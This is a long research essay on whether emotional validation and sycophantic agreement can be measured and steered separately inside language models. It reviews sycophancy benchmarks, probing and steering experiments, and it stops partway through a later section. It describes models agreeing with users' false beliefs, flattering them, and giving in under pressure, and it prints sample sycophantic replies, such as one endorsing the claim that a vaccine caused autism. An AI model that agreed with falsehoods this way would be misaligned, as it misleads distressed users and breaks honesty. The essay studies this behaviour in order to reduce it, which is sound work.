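# Can emotional validation and epistemic agreement be separated inside language models?

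## Validating a feeling, agreeing with a belief, and what it means for a model to keep them apart

People now bring their troubles as well as their questions to large language models, the kind of program that writes ChatGPT's and Claude's replies. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which more than one in eight American adolescents and young adults, and nearly a quarter of American adults, used such systems for mental health support. A reply to someone in distress can offer emotional validation, epistemic agreement, or both. Emotional validation means telling the person that their feeling is understandable in their situation, without judging whether their beliefs are true. Epistemic agreement means endorsing one of their claims as true.

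Developers would like models to comfort users without agreeing with their false beliefs. That depends partly on separate quantities inside the model driving the two behaviours, so that a developer can adjust one and leave the other alone. If a single quantity drives both, making the model more comforting also makes it agree more. There is some reason to worry that the two are linked, since training a model to be warm can also make it more prone to error.

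Suppose a mother writes, "My son got his autism diagnosis today. I took him for his MMR vaccine and that's what did it. I feel sick with guilt." The MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, does not cause autism. Here are four short replies to her.

| | Agrees with the belief | Corrects the belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "I'm so sorry today has been this hard. Yes, the vaccine did it, but you couldn't have known." | "I'm so sorry today has been this hard. Of course you feel guilty if you think you caused it. You didn't, though. The vaccine doesn't cause autism." |
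| **Cold** | "Yes. The MMR vaccine caused it." | "No. The MMR vaccine does not cause autism." |

Hardly anyone would want a reply that agrees with their belief without validating their feelings, but an experimenter needs such replies. Without them, every reply in the data that agrees with the belief also validates the feelings, and the experimenter can't tell whether a measurement has detected agreement or validation.

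Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, draw a similar grid for the case of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. The rows separate receptive replies from dismissive ones, and the columns record whether the user's opinion changes the model's judgement. They want models to acknowledge that the poem is easy to like and still point out serious flaws in it, which they call receptive independence.

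### The clinical idea of validation

Psychotherapists distinguished validation from agreement long before the distinction mattered for software. The American psychologist Marsha Linehan made validation a core technique of dialectical behaviour therapy, a talking treatment for borderline personality disorder and suicidal behaviour. The experimental study *The who and what of validation* restates her definition of validation as communicating to someone that their responses make sense within their life context or situation. The therapy balances validation with pressure on the patient to change their behaviour, which a therapist could not apply if validating required agreeing.

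Later clinical writing states the distinction more directly. *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* defines validation as a form of understanding and acceptance, "distinct from agreement or approval". The young people who contributed to that research complained of clinicians who skipped the feeling and went straight to fixing the problem. They wanted to hear remarks like "oh that must be really bad for you", which don't agree with any claim about the facts. Harvard Health's *Validation* describes a mother whose daughter was refusing to leave the house. The mother sat down and said, "You really don't want to go." She didn't argue or give in, and they went out.

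A dialogue published by NHS Scotland shows a therapist using the technique on a doubtful belief. Her patient, Bill, had expected a call from a friend. When it never came, he took this to mean that the friend no longer liked him, and he cut himself. The therapist tells him that his anger is understandable and that "anyone would if they thought their friend had snubbed them". She then asks how he knew for sure that the friend had let him down on purpose. The clause "if they thought" ties the anger to what Bill believed, so she can question the belief without taking back the comfort.

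Clinical validation also covers thoughts. *The who and what of validation* quotes another formulation, "finding the truth in what we feel and think", and a therapist who finds some truth in a thought has begun to agree with it. A narrower definition, in which emotional validation applies only to feelings, is more useful for research on language models.

### Warmth, empathy, praise and agreement

Replies that validate a feeling may also show warmth, empathy or sycophantic praise. Warmth is how strongly a reply signals friendliness and good intent. "Happy to help, and good luck with the move!" is warm, but there is no feeling for it to validate. Researchers score text as empathic when it expresses an emotional response to the user's situation or an understanding of it, and the score is not evidence of inner experience. "Oh no, how awful" is empathic but doesn't tell the user that their reaction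 makes sense. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, regardless of what they have claimed, such as "You are the most devoted mother imaginable."

Agreement can also be divided into two kinds. Genuine agreement endorses a true claim, which is unobjectionable. Sycophantic agreement endorses a false claim even though the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. Without the neutral question, sycophancy could be confused with a different mistake, in which the model has learned a falsehood.

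Chi and colleagues tested whether such behaviours occur separately in practice. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other language models then scored every reply on nine behaviours. One was emotional validation, which the rubric limited to calling the user's feelings understandable. Two others were agreement with the user's account of what caused the trouble and agreement with the user's moral view of other people.

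A factor analysis, which groups behaviours that rise and fall together, sorted the nine into three clusters. Emotional validation fell into the one Chi and colleagues call Soothe, and both kinds of agreement fell into Endorse. The third, Reframe, covers offering the user another way to see things. Soothe and Endorse had a correlation of 0.04 across 8,930 replies, so how soothing a reply was gave almost no hint of whether it agreed. Personas also affected the two differently. Both the friend and the therapist instruction made replies more soothing, but the friend endorsed more than the default did and the therapist endorsed less.

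This is about the cleanest separation anyone has found in the text of replies, but it has complications. Each soothing behaviour appeared in at least 80% of replies, so replies differed mostly in how strongly they showed it. Venting posts drew more soothing and more endorsement than advice posts did, so the two can rise together when the user's message invites both. Emotional amplification, where the reply intensifies the feeling, clustered with agreement, though it may seem similar to validation. Ordinary readers were also poor at spotting the difference. By majority vote, they caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified.

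Most importantly, the study covers what one model wrote. Validation and agreement can vary independently in a model's replies even when the same machinery inside the model produces both.

### ELEPHANT, where validation counts as sycophancy

The best-known measure of sycophancy in personal advice counts emotional validation as sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person hopes to keep up in company. It lists five behaviours that preserve face: emotional validation, moral endorsement, indirect language, indirect action and acceptance of the user's framing. The final version, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reduces the list to validation, indirectness, framing and moral sycophancy, and applies it to 11 models.

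GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labels each reply from a model 1 if it validates the user and 0 if it does not, and labels a human reply to the same post in the same way. The score is the average label for the model's replies minus the average for the human replies, so zero means that the model validates as often as people do. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, models validated the user in 72% of cases and humans in 22%.

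Cheng and colleagues write that the appropriateness of validation depends heavily on context, and they subtract the human rate to allow for the ordinary amount. But the human replies mostly come from strangers on the internet, whose habits are a doubtful standard for how much comfort a grieving or frightened person should get. Their definition of validation sycophancy also combines feelings with beliefs, because it covers "validating the users' emotions and perspectives", and a perspective usually contains beliefs.

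Of the four replies to the mother, the warm correction and the warm agreement would both score 1 for validation, so the validation score alone isn't enough to distinguish the good reply from the harmful one. A model could also lower its score just by becoming colder.

Something close to this happened in one of the benchmark's experiments. Cheng and colleagues tested a released version of Meta's open model Llama-70B that other researchers had modified to be more truthful by intervening on its internal activity. On the open-ended questions, its validation score was 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary model, while its score for accepting the user's framing was 0.28, compared with 0.30. The intervention greatly reduced validation but barely changed the model's uncritical acceptance of the user's framing. The smaller Llama-8B hardly changed on either score, so the pattern may be specific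 to the larger model.

Separating validation from agreement also changes how to read the benchmark's test of moral consistency. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, chose cases where readers had cleared the poster, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the wrongdoer's side. A model with a consistent moral view should clear only one party, but on average models cleared both in 48% of pairs. They also validated both in 60% of pairs, which is not inconsistent, since both people in a quarrel can be hurt and have understandable feelings about it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each cleared both sides in only 15% of pairs, while validating both in 44% and 52% respectively. The comparison is rough because the verdicts came from one-word answers and the validation from full replies, but these two models seem to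 often comfort whoever is writing while mostly holding to one judgement.

Isley and colleagues tested the worry about measurement directly. They took human comments telling a poster that they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite each one to be more receptive, for instance by acknowledging the poster's perspective, while keeping the verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored markedly higher for social sycophancy on four indicators, three of them from ELEPHANT. A rewrite can still say "you were wrong" while making the fault seem less serious or the verdict harder to notice. Even so, the result shows that a gentler manner is enough to raise the score.

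Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary elsewhere in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They count a reply as sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief; the reply shifts towards it; and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for example by leaving a false premise unexamined. By this definition, the warm correction to the mother is ordinary empathy, because validation is a fault only when it distorts what the user understands.

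In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Behaviours that cater to the user's position averaged above 1, whether explicit or subtle. Behaviours that cater to the user as a person averaged 1.15 when explicit, like flattery, and 0.14 when expressed through tone or softened feedback. Individual experts disagreed widely on any given item. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with explicit agreement with a checkable error and 11 with explicit validation of emotions, so a result about "sycophancy" is more often than not about agreement.

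### When a validation carries a belief

Some sentences both validate a feeling and agree with a belief. "That sounds painful" commits the writer only to the claim that the user is in pain. "You are right to be angry" also commits the writer to the claim that a wrong was done, because anger is justified only if there was one. Similarly, guilt is justified only if the person is at fault, and fear only if there is danger. Telling the mother "You are right to feel guilty" therefore implies that the vaccine harmed her son.

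We can usually tell validation from agreement by asking whether the sentence would still hold if the user's belief turned out to be false. "I'm so sorry today has been this hard" would still hold. So would "Of course you feel guilty if you think you caused it", because it ties the guilt to what the user thinks. "You have every right to be furious with that doctor" would not, so it expresses agreement even though it is phrased as comfort.

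Other phrases are harder to classify. "Your feelings are valid" can mean that the feelings are understandable or that they are warranted. The meaning of "Anyone in your position would be angry" depends on whether "your position" refers to the actual situation or the user's description of it. ELEPHANT's example of validation, "You're right to feel this way", suggests that the feeling is warranted, which implies agreement with the belief behind it. So some of what the benchmark counts as emotional validation is harmless, but some may be epistemic agreement.

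Silence about a user's belief raises a different problem. Suppose a reply to the mother offers four kind sentences and never mentions the vaccine. It endorses nothing, so it is not strictly epistemic agreement. But Ye and colleagues list continuing a conversation without addressing a user's error as an implicit form of sycophancy, and the mother might well take the silence as agreement.

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) devised a deletion test in which a rater mentally removes every purely supportive sentence and asks whether a complete reply remains. They use it to catch replies that comfort people instead of helping them, but it also shows where a reply keeps its verdict on a claim. The warm correction to the mother still contains the correction once the comfort is removed, whereas nothing remains of the four kind sentences. The test fails on "You are right to be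 angry" because deleting the comfort also deletes the verdict.

To write the therapist's conditional, "if you think you caused it", a model also has to keep track of what the user believes separately from whether the belief is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that models often fail at this. When asked to confirm that a user held a false belief, models tended to check the claim and override the user's statement. Adding a single instruction raised their accuracy, which suggests that the failures came more from confusion about the task than from inability.

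The hard cases matter for the later discussion of model internals. A researcher whose examples of validation include many like "you're right to feel that way" has mixed agreement into the sample before measuring anything.

### Reading and changing the inside of a model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token it holds a long list of numbers, often several thousand. Each layer computes something from that list and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running list the residual stream and the numbers at a given layer and token the activations. The list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector along which some property of the text or the model's behaviour varies.

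The simplest way to look for a property in a model's activations is to train a probe. The researcher gathers texts with and without the property, records the activations for each text, and fits a simple classifier, typically one that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers usually measure how well the probe works on new texts with the AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random text with the property higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups of texts, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the property, such as exclamation marks in warm texts.

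Difference-in-means is cruder but often works about as well. The researcher averages the activations over examples with the behaviour, then subtracts the average over examples without it. The result is a direction pointing from the examples without the behaviour towards those with it.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 or 0.03 of zero, so 0.6 is a very large overlap and even 0.1 is larger than chance would explain. However, real activations do not spread evenly in all directions, so a cosine can also reflect features that nearly all text shares.

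Unlike probes and cosines, which only observe the model, activation steering intervenes on it. While the model is writing, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to its activations and looks at how the text changes. If adding a warmth direction makes replies warmer, the direction has some causal effect on warmth. Any change in agreement during the same run is a cross-effect, meaning a change in a behaviour that was not the target. If the multiple is too large, the model produces gibberish.

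All these methods require the researcher to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead starts from the model's activations. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary, often of tens of thousands. Researchers call the dictionary entries sparse features because only a few are active on any given text. They guess a label for each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

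### Four tests of separation

With these tools, "separate" can mean at least four things. In rising order of strength:

1. **Reading apart.** A probe picks out validation among replies that all agree, or all disagree, and another picks out agreement among replies that are all warm or all cold.
2. **Different directions.** The directions for the two behaviours have a low cosine.
3. **Separate steering.** Pushing along one direction changes its own behaviour and leaves the other intact, and the same holds the other way round. This is a double dissociation, a term from brain research, where two patients with opposite deficits show that two abilities can fail independently.
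4. **Separate training.** Further training changes one behaviour for good and leaves the other where it was.

Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the next. Probes can measure two properties separately even when their directions nearly coincide. Suppose that each activation is the sum of two vectors, one multiplied by the amount of warmth and the other by the amount of agreement. As long as the vectors are not parallel, we can recover both amounts with simple algebra, whether the cosine between them is 0.1 or 0.95. Only noise makes the estimates inaccurate, and less noise is enough to do so at 0.95.

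Steering a model towards validation can still change how much it agrees, even if the two have different directions. Layers after the intervention mix their inputs nonlinearly. A later layer might soften corrections whenever the warmth component is high, so steering along warmth would also change agreement, even though the two directions were perpendicular where the researcher measured them. A direction may also correlate with a behaviour without helping to produce it, in which case steering along it does nothing. A steering experiment therefore has to show that the intended behaviour changed before the lack of change in the other counts as evidence that they are separate.

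Even a clean double dissociation under steering does not show that training can change validation and agreement separately. Steering adds one chosen vector without changing the model's weights, whereas training changes the weights in whatever way makes the training examples more likely or better rewarded. If the warm examples also tend to defer to the user, the simplest adjustment may increase both behaviours, no matter how separable they were before training.

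In the ELEPHANT experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-8B to validate users less. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of replies and shifts it towards the preferred one. On new open-ended questions, the validation score fell from 0.59 to −0.12, while acceptance of the user's framing stayed close to its original level (0.27, compared with 0.30). This suggests that validation can be trained separately from agreement, if accepting a framing can stand in for agreement. But on a set of statements loaded with shaky assumptions, framing acceptance also fell, from 0.32 to 0.11, so the result depends on the test set. When they trained the model against framing acceptance instead, that score barely moved on either set, so the experiment cannot show whether framing acceptance can be reduced without affecting validation.

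Failure at a lower level also does not imply failure at a higher one. Training might still separate two behaviours that overlap heavily in an existing model, since it can build distinctions that the model lacked.

### Two directions with a cosine of 0.6

In a two-dimensional example, let the warmth direction be w = (1, 0) and the agreement direction be a = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their overlap, measured by cosine, is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

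If the readout is linear, the amount of agreement in the model's behaviour is the dot product of its activations with a. Steering one unit along w to add warmth then also adds 0.6 units of agreement, because the dot product of w and a is 0.6. Steering along a adds warmth at the same rate. Real models are not linear throughout, so this is a first guess at the cross-effect, and an experiment has to check it against the model's actual replies.

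The overlap between warmth and agreement may come from the examples used to measure it. Suppose a model keeps warmth and agreement on two perpendicular directions of equal strength, and a researcher computes a warmth direction by difference-in-means from replies where seven in eight of the warm ones agree with the user but only one in eight of the cold ones does. Subtracting the averages gives one unit of true warmth plus 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75 units of agreement. That vector has length 1.25, so its cosine with the true agreement direction is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6, all of it due to the imbalance in the examples. With equal numbers of warm-agreeing, warm-disagreeing, cold-agreeing and cold-disagreeing replies, the agreement component would cancel out.

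Whatever its origin, a researcher may try to remove the overlap by subtraction. What remains of one direction after its overlap with another is gone is a residual direction. For warmth, that is w − 0.6a = (0.64, −0.48). For agreement, it is a − 0.6w = (0, 0.8). Each has length 0.8. Rescaled to length 1, they have these effects under the linear readouts:

| Steering by one unit along | Change in warmth | Change in agreement |
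|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Agreement | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Residual warmth | 0.8 | 0 |
| Residual agreement | 0 | 0.8 |

The cross-effects have vanished, but each direction has lost a fifth of its power. The two residuals are not independent of each other. Their dot product is 0.64 × 0 + (−0.48) × 0.8 = −0.384, and dividing by the product of their lengths, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, gives a cosine of −0.6. In general, if two directions have a cosine of c and we subtract from each its overlap with the other, the residuals have a cosine of −c.

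Subtraction alone turns an overlap of +0.6 between warmth and agreement into an overlap of −0.6 between their residuals, so the minus sign is not evidence that the model treats the two as opposites. For the same reason, adding a unit of residual warmth lowers agreement by 0.6 when agreement is measured along its residual, but leaves the original agreement readout unchanged.

Subtracting the shared part from just one of the two directions avoids this. If it is subtracted from agreement, the original warmth direction and the residual agreement direction are exactly perpendicular. But then everything the two have in common counts as warmth, whereas it would all count as agreement if it were subtracted from warmth instead. There is no geometric reason to prefer either choice. To find out what the shared part does, a researcher has to steer the model along it and read the replies.

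## Praise and agreement steered separately: the Cincinnati experiments

Researchers at the University of Cincinnati made the most direct attempt to steer two sycophantic behaviours separately. They first posted their results in September 2025 and have revised them since. They compared agreement with praise and did not study emotional validation. Their experiment is still the best available template for testing validation, because they built balanced examples, checked what the model could answer correctly, and measured whether steering one behaviour affected the other.

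### Building the examples

The Cincinnati group distinguished sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. In their simplest dataset, the user states a belief about a sum and asks what the model believes. There are four cases, because the user's claim can be true or false and the model can agree or disagree with it.

| | User believes 18 − 12 = 6 | User believes 18 − 12 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
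| **Reply agrees** | Answers 6: genuine agreement | Answers 5: sycophantic agreement |
| **Reply disagrees** | Answers 5: incorrect disagreement | Answers 6: correct disagreement |

Agreeing with a user that 18 − 12 = 5 is sycophantic only if the model can do the subtraction. The group therefore first asked the model each question neutrally and kept the question if the model passed two checks. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most likely answer (a gap of 1.0 in log-probability), and it had to appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies.

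The experiments used 8,000 arithmetic items and eight factual datasets of about 4,000 items each. The factual datasets covered which country a city is in, what Spanish words mean, which of two numbers is larger, and various true and false claims about the world.

To add praise, they put a flattering remark before the answer, such as "That's a truly insightful question." Other replies opened with a similar remark that did not flatter, like "That's a passable question" or "You are not exceptional." Without these controls, a probe could score well just by detecting that the reply begins with a comment about the user. They also made sure the praise was excessive by introducing the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, for whom subtracting 12 from 18 is trivial.

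The researchers computed difference-in-means directions from the activations at the marker that ends each reply. Because the replies came from templates, these directions describe how a model represents a deferential or flattering reply written by someone else, which may differ from how it generates one.

### Two kinds of agreement diverge, and praise stays apart

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. Praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement throughout, which is low but still more than chance would produce.

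The group found the same pattern in five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, they used activations from early layers to classify examples. They recognised only 5,763 of 10,000 cases of sycophantic agreement and mistook most of the rest for genuine agreement. With activations from late layers, they recognised 9,251. They could tell agreement from disagreement almost perfectly even in the early layers. So these models seem to represent first that a reply agrees, and only later whether it agrees with something false.

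The cosine could be near zero even if the model has only one kind of agreement. Suppose it has one direction, A, for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular direction, T, for giving a true answer. Switching from correcting a false claim to endorsing it moves the activations along A − T, because the reply now agrees but is false. Switching from disputing a true claim to endorsing it moves them along A + T. The dot product of A − T and A + T is |A|² − |T|², which is zero when A and T are equally long. In early layers, where T has not yet appeared, both differences equal A, so their cosine is 1.

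This simpler explanation would also account for selective steering. Adding A − T pushes the language model towards accepting false claims, but on true claims the two parts oppose each other. The explanation requires A and T to have similar lengths, which would be something of a coincidence. If it is right, the developer still gets a vector that reduces sycophantic agreement without reducing genuine agreement, but it works by combining agreement with truth.

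The group combined flattering remarks with both true and false answers, so neither A nor T would contribute much to a praise direction computed from balanced examples. The low cosines between praise and agreement are therefore better evidence of separate representations than the low cosine between the two kinds of agreement.

### What steering changed

The group then added multiples of each direction to the residual stream and measured all three behaviours. In Qwen3-30B, steering along sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.63 percentage points on average and the others by 1.02, about 6% as much. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along praise changed praise by 38.75 points and the others by 7.89, about 20% as much. The side effect in Llama is substantial, and a developer who used this vector to make the model flatter less could not assume that its agreement would stay the same.

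The experiment measured praise narrowly. The model had to complete the phrase "you are" with a single adjective, and a classifier with 97.9% accuracy on held-out examples scored the result as negative, neutral or positive. Because the prompt forced the model to describe the user, the experiment shows that steering made a required description more or less flattering, but not that it would make the model start or stop praising people in ordinary replies.

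To summarise how cleanly a direction works, the group defined a selectivity ratio for each layer:

s = |change in the target behaviour| ÷ max(ε, |largest change in another behaviour|)

The small constant ε, for example 0.01, prevents division by zero. The researchers then averaged s across layers. A ratio of 10 means the target moved ten times as far as anything else.

Averaging ratios can overstate selectivity. If steering changes the target by 40 points at each of two layers, and the largest cross-effect is 10 points at one and 0.5 at the other, the ratios are 4 and 80, with a mean of 42. Yet the average target effect is only 7.6 times the average cross-effect, and at one layer the cross-effect is a quarter of the target effect. The first version of the paper gave praise in Llama-3.1-8B a mean selectivity of 36.8, the highest of any direction in any model. Dividing the average target effect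 by the average cross-effect in the revised version gives 4.9. The runs may also have changed between versions, but percentage points are safer to rely on.

The group steered three of the five models it studied: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B. For the other two, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the evidence comes only from reading their activations.

### Removing one behaviour's directions

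As a further check, the Cincinnati group removed one behaviour from the activations, then looked for the others. At each layer, they took the directions for a behaviour from all the datasets, found the subspace these directions span, and subtracted each activation's component in that subspace. If U is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, an activation h becomes h − UUᵀh.

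Removing the subspace for sycophantic agreement lowered the AUROC for detecting it to between 0.44 and 0.55, which is chance. Algebra more or less guarantees this, since the detector takes the dot product with the deleted direction. The effects on detecting the other behaviors are more informative. In Qwen3-30B, removing praise did not affect the detection of either kind of agreement, and removing either kind of agreement left praise detectable. Removing genuine agreement did make sycophantic agreement harder to detect in roughly the first ten layers, as one would expect if the two share a direction there.

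They also steered with residual directions, which they made by removing from each behaviour's direction its overlap with the other two. Steering still worked and remained selective, so the effect did not come entirely from a shared component. But the directions already barely overlapped in the later layers, so there was little to remove, and the result adds only modestly to the original steering experiment.

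### Weaker effects on harder questions

Arithmetic with a templated reply is very unlike conversation, so the group also tried TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In the version they used, the user suggests an answer. For example, a user asks what is underneath Denver airport and guesses that it is a secret military base. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of 2,451 cases and with a true suggestion in 6.2%. The table shows the percentage-point change in each rate after steering at layer 46.

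| Direction | Multiple | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | −32 | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Sycophantic agreement | +32 | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Genuine agreement | −32 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Genuine agreement | +32 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Praise | −32 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Praise | +32 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The sycophantic direction is still selective, but it removes less than a tenth of the agreement with misinformation. The cross-effects are also too small to measure precisely. A change of 0.1 points in 2,451 answers is two or three answers, so a selectivity ratio with that change in its denominator could double or halve by chance. The group also did not apply its knowledge filter to this dataset, so some of the agreement with false claims is probably due to ignorance.

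The praise rows show that adding a flattery vector hardly affects agreement, but they don't measure its effect on praise, because the dataset contains none. On SYCON-Bench, which tests whether a model holds its position while a user presses it over several turns, the effects were again weaker than on the templates.

Harmful and useful agreement may be harder to separate once the user argues back. Ma, Zou and colleagues found that giving in to unsupported pressure and changing an answer in response to evidence rely on many of the same neurons and attention heads (*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, 2026). They also found that the steering directions for the two behaviors are positively aligned.

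### Why one "sycophancy" vector can move several behaviours

Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" as a single thing, which may seem odd if praise and agreement have different directions. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used a vector built from multiple-choice opinion questions. They tried it on a user who proposed eating only dessert at every meal. Adding the vector made Llama 2 call this "a great idea" and list its pleasures. When they subtracted it, the model said it understood the user's enthusiasm, then explained why the diet was unhealthy.

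The Cincinnati group answer that a coarse vector can affect several distinct behaviours at once, and they cite a theorem published by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Suppose a researcher labels examples as sycophantic or not, perhaps carelessly, and computes the difference in mean activations between the two groups, δ. Under the theorem, any linear score that predicts those labels better than a constant guess has weights with a positive dot product with δ, so adding δ to the activations raises the score.

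The proof is that a zero or negative dot product would make the score no higher on average for the examples labelled sycophantic than for the rest, and such a score cannot beat a constant guess under the usual measures of error. So if the examples labelled sycophantic contain more agreement and more praise than the rest, δ will increase both, even when the model represents them along perpendicular directions.

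This shows that coarse steering can succeed even when the mechanisms are separate. The theorem gives the sign of each effect but not its size, and it applies only to properties that correlate with the labels. The dessert example may not meet that last condition, because Panickssery and colleagues' paired prompts differed only in the answer letter at the end and contained no praise. For the theorem to explain the enthusiasm, the model's internal score for praise must already have been higher after the agreeing letter, which would mean that agreement and praise are somewhat linked outside balanced templates. Alternatively, the model may have written enthusiastically because its reply had opened by endorsing an all-dessert diet.

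*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) provides better evidence that coarse directions have side effects. Buchan computed a direction in Llama-3-8B by subtracting average activations before agreement from those before disagreement, then used it to steer the model as it answered users who took opposite sides of a question. On matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs, agreement fell by 92% for one set of stances and 75% for the opposite set. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 20%.

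Buchan found that agreement on opinions and agreement on facts occupied largely different subspaces, but his steering direction overlapped with both about equally. He had not separated the two kinds of agreement when he computed the direction. The Cincinnati group separated true claims from false ones and got a more selective vector. The lesson for developers is to decide which behaviours the labels should distinguish before computing a direction, and then to measure the behaviours that steering should leave unchanged.

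### Praise is an easier case than validation

The Cincinnati researchers distinguish praise from emotional validation in a follow-up paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026). They count "That is a brilliant insight" as praise but not "I understand why you feel that way". Ye and colleagues also separate the two in their taxonomy, placing praise under the user's traits and validation under the user's emotions.

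The original experiments did not test validation, as the group acknowledge, and they do not assume in their later work that it would behave like praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that praise and the subtler behaviours measured by ELEPHANT, including validation, express the same tendency to affirm the user and differ mainly in how explicit they are. If so, validation might share a direction with praise, and perhaps also be independent of agreement. The Cincinnati data cannot show whether this is true because they contain no validating replies.

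The result also may not cover praise as models normally produce it. Vennemeyer and colleagues had human annotators look for excessive praise in GPT-5.4's replies. They found it in 2.8% of replies about school mathematics and 49.6% of replies about moral questions, so the steering experiments studied praise in a setting where a model seldom overdoes it. Most excessive praise in the follow-up was also for what the user had produced, rather than for the user. Calling a shallow moral argument strong and nuanced comes much closer to endorsing it than saying "you are brilliant" does to endorsing the user's sum.

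Praise and agreement look less completely separate when the flattery is itself a way of agreeing rather than a phrase added before the answer. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had a model play personas that deferred to users out of warmth, a wish to flatter or fear of conflict. The researchers could tell the three apart perfectly from the model's activations, but all three shared a dominant direction.

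Validation poses a further difficulty because the emotion can depend on the disputed belief. Whether a professor is brilliant has no bearing on whether 18 − 12 = 5, but a mother's guilt may rest on her belief that the vaccine caused her son's autism. To explain why her guilt is understandable, a reply has to mention that belief, and the wording can easily slip from "if you think you caused it" to "because you caused it". I would be cautious about using the low praise cosines to predict results for validation, where the overlap could well be larger.

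### What a version with validation would need

An experimenter could keep the Cincinnati design and replace its materials.

| Part of the experiment | With praise | With validation |
|---|---|---|
| **User's message** | A claim about a sum | A feeling, and a checkable belief behind it |
| **Added remark** | "That's a truly insightful question." | "Of course you feel guilty if you think you caused it." |
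| **Control remark** | "That's a passable question." | "You mentioned feeling guilty." |
| **Measure when steering** | One adjective after "you are" | Whole replies, scored separately for validation and agreement |

The messages would have to include true beliefs as well as false ones. The experimenter could pair the mother who blames the MMR vaccine with a dog owner who feels guilty because his dog fell ill after he fed it grapes, which can poison dogs. Each reply would either agree or disagree with the belief, and either validate the feeling or not. Since the belief itself can be true or false, this gives eight combinations. The knowledge filter stays the same. The experimenter asks the model neutrally whether the vaccine causes autism and whether grapes harm dogs, and drops any question it gets wrong.

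Every validating remark should still hold if the belief turned out to be false, which rules out "You're right to feel guilty". The remarks should also vary in wording and position in the reply, with some phrasings held out for testing, so that the direction does not just pick out a stock opening.

Scoring is harder here than in arithmetic, where the model has to give a number and so must either agree or disagree. A reply to the mother may neither endorse the belief nor correct it. Steering towards validation might eliminate corrections without changing the rate of endorsement, and a score that counts only endorsements would not show this. Raters would need to record whether each reply endorses the belief, corrects it or does neither.

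The experiment would also have to be large, because its main claim would be that steering did not change how often the model corrects false beliefs. If the unsteered model corrects them half the time, an experimenter would need separate samples of about 1,600 replies each from the steered and unsteered models to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point fall at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point fall, about the size of the cross-effect in Qwen3-30B, would take roughly 39,000 replies from each.

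## Whether agreement has one direction or several

An experimenter who wants to change validation without changing agreement needs to know how the model represents agreement. If all agreement lies along one direction, checking that direction is enough. But a model might use one direction for agreeing with a false claim, another for sharing a user's taste, and a third for giving in to pressure. Steering towards validation could then leave the first unchanged but shift the other two. Several groups looked for such directions in 2026, but none scored emotional validation separately from agreement.

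### Giving in on facts and on opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares two kinds of sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the assistant corrects a user's false claim, then accepts it when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the assistant first takes a neutral position on a question with no correct answer, then adopts the user's opinion as its own.

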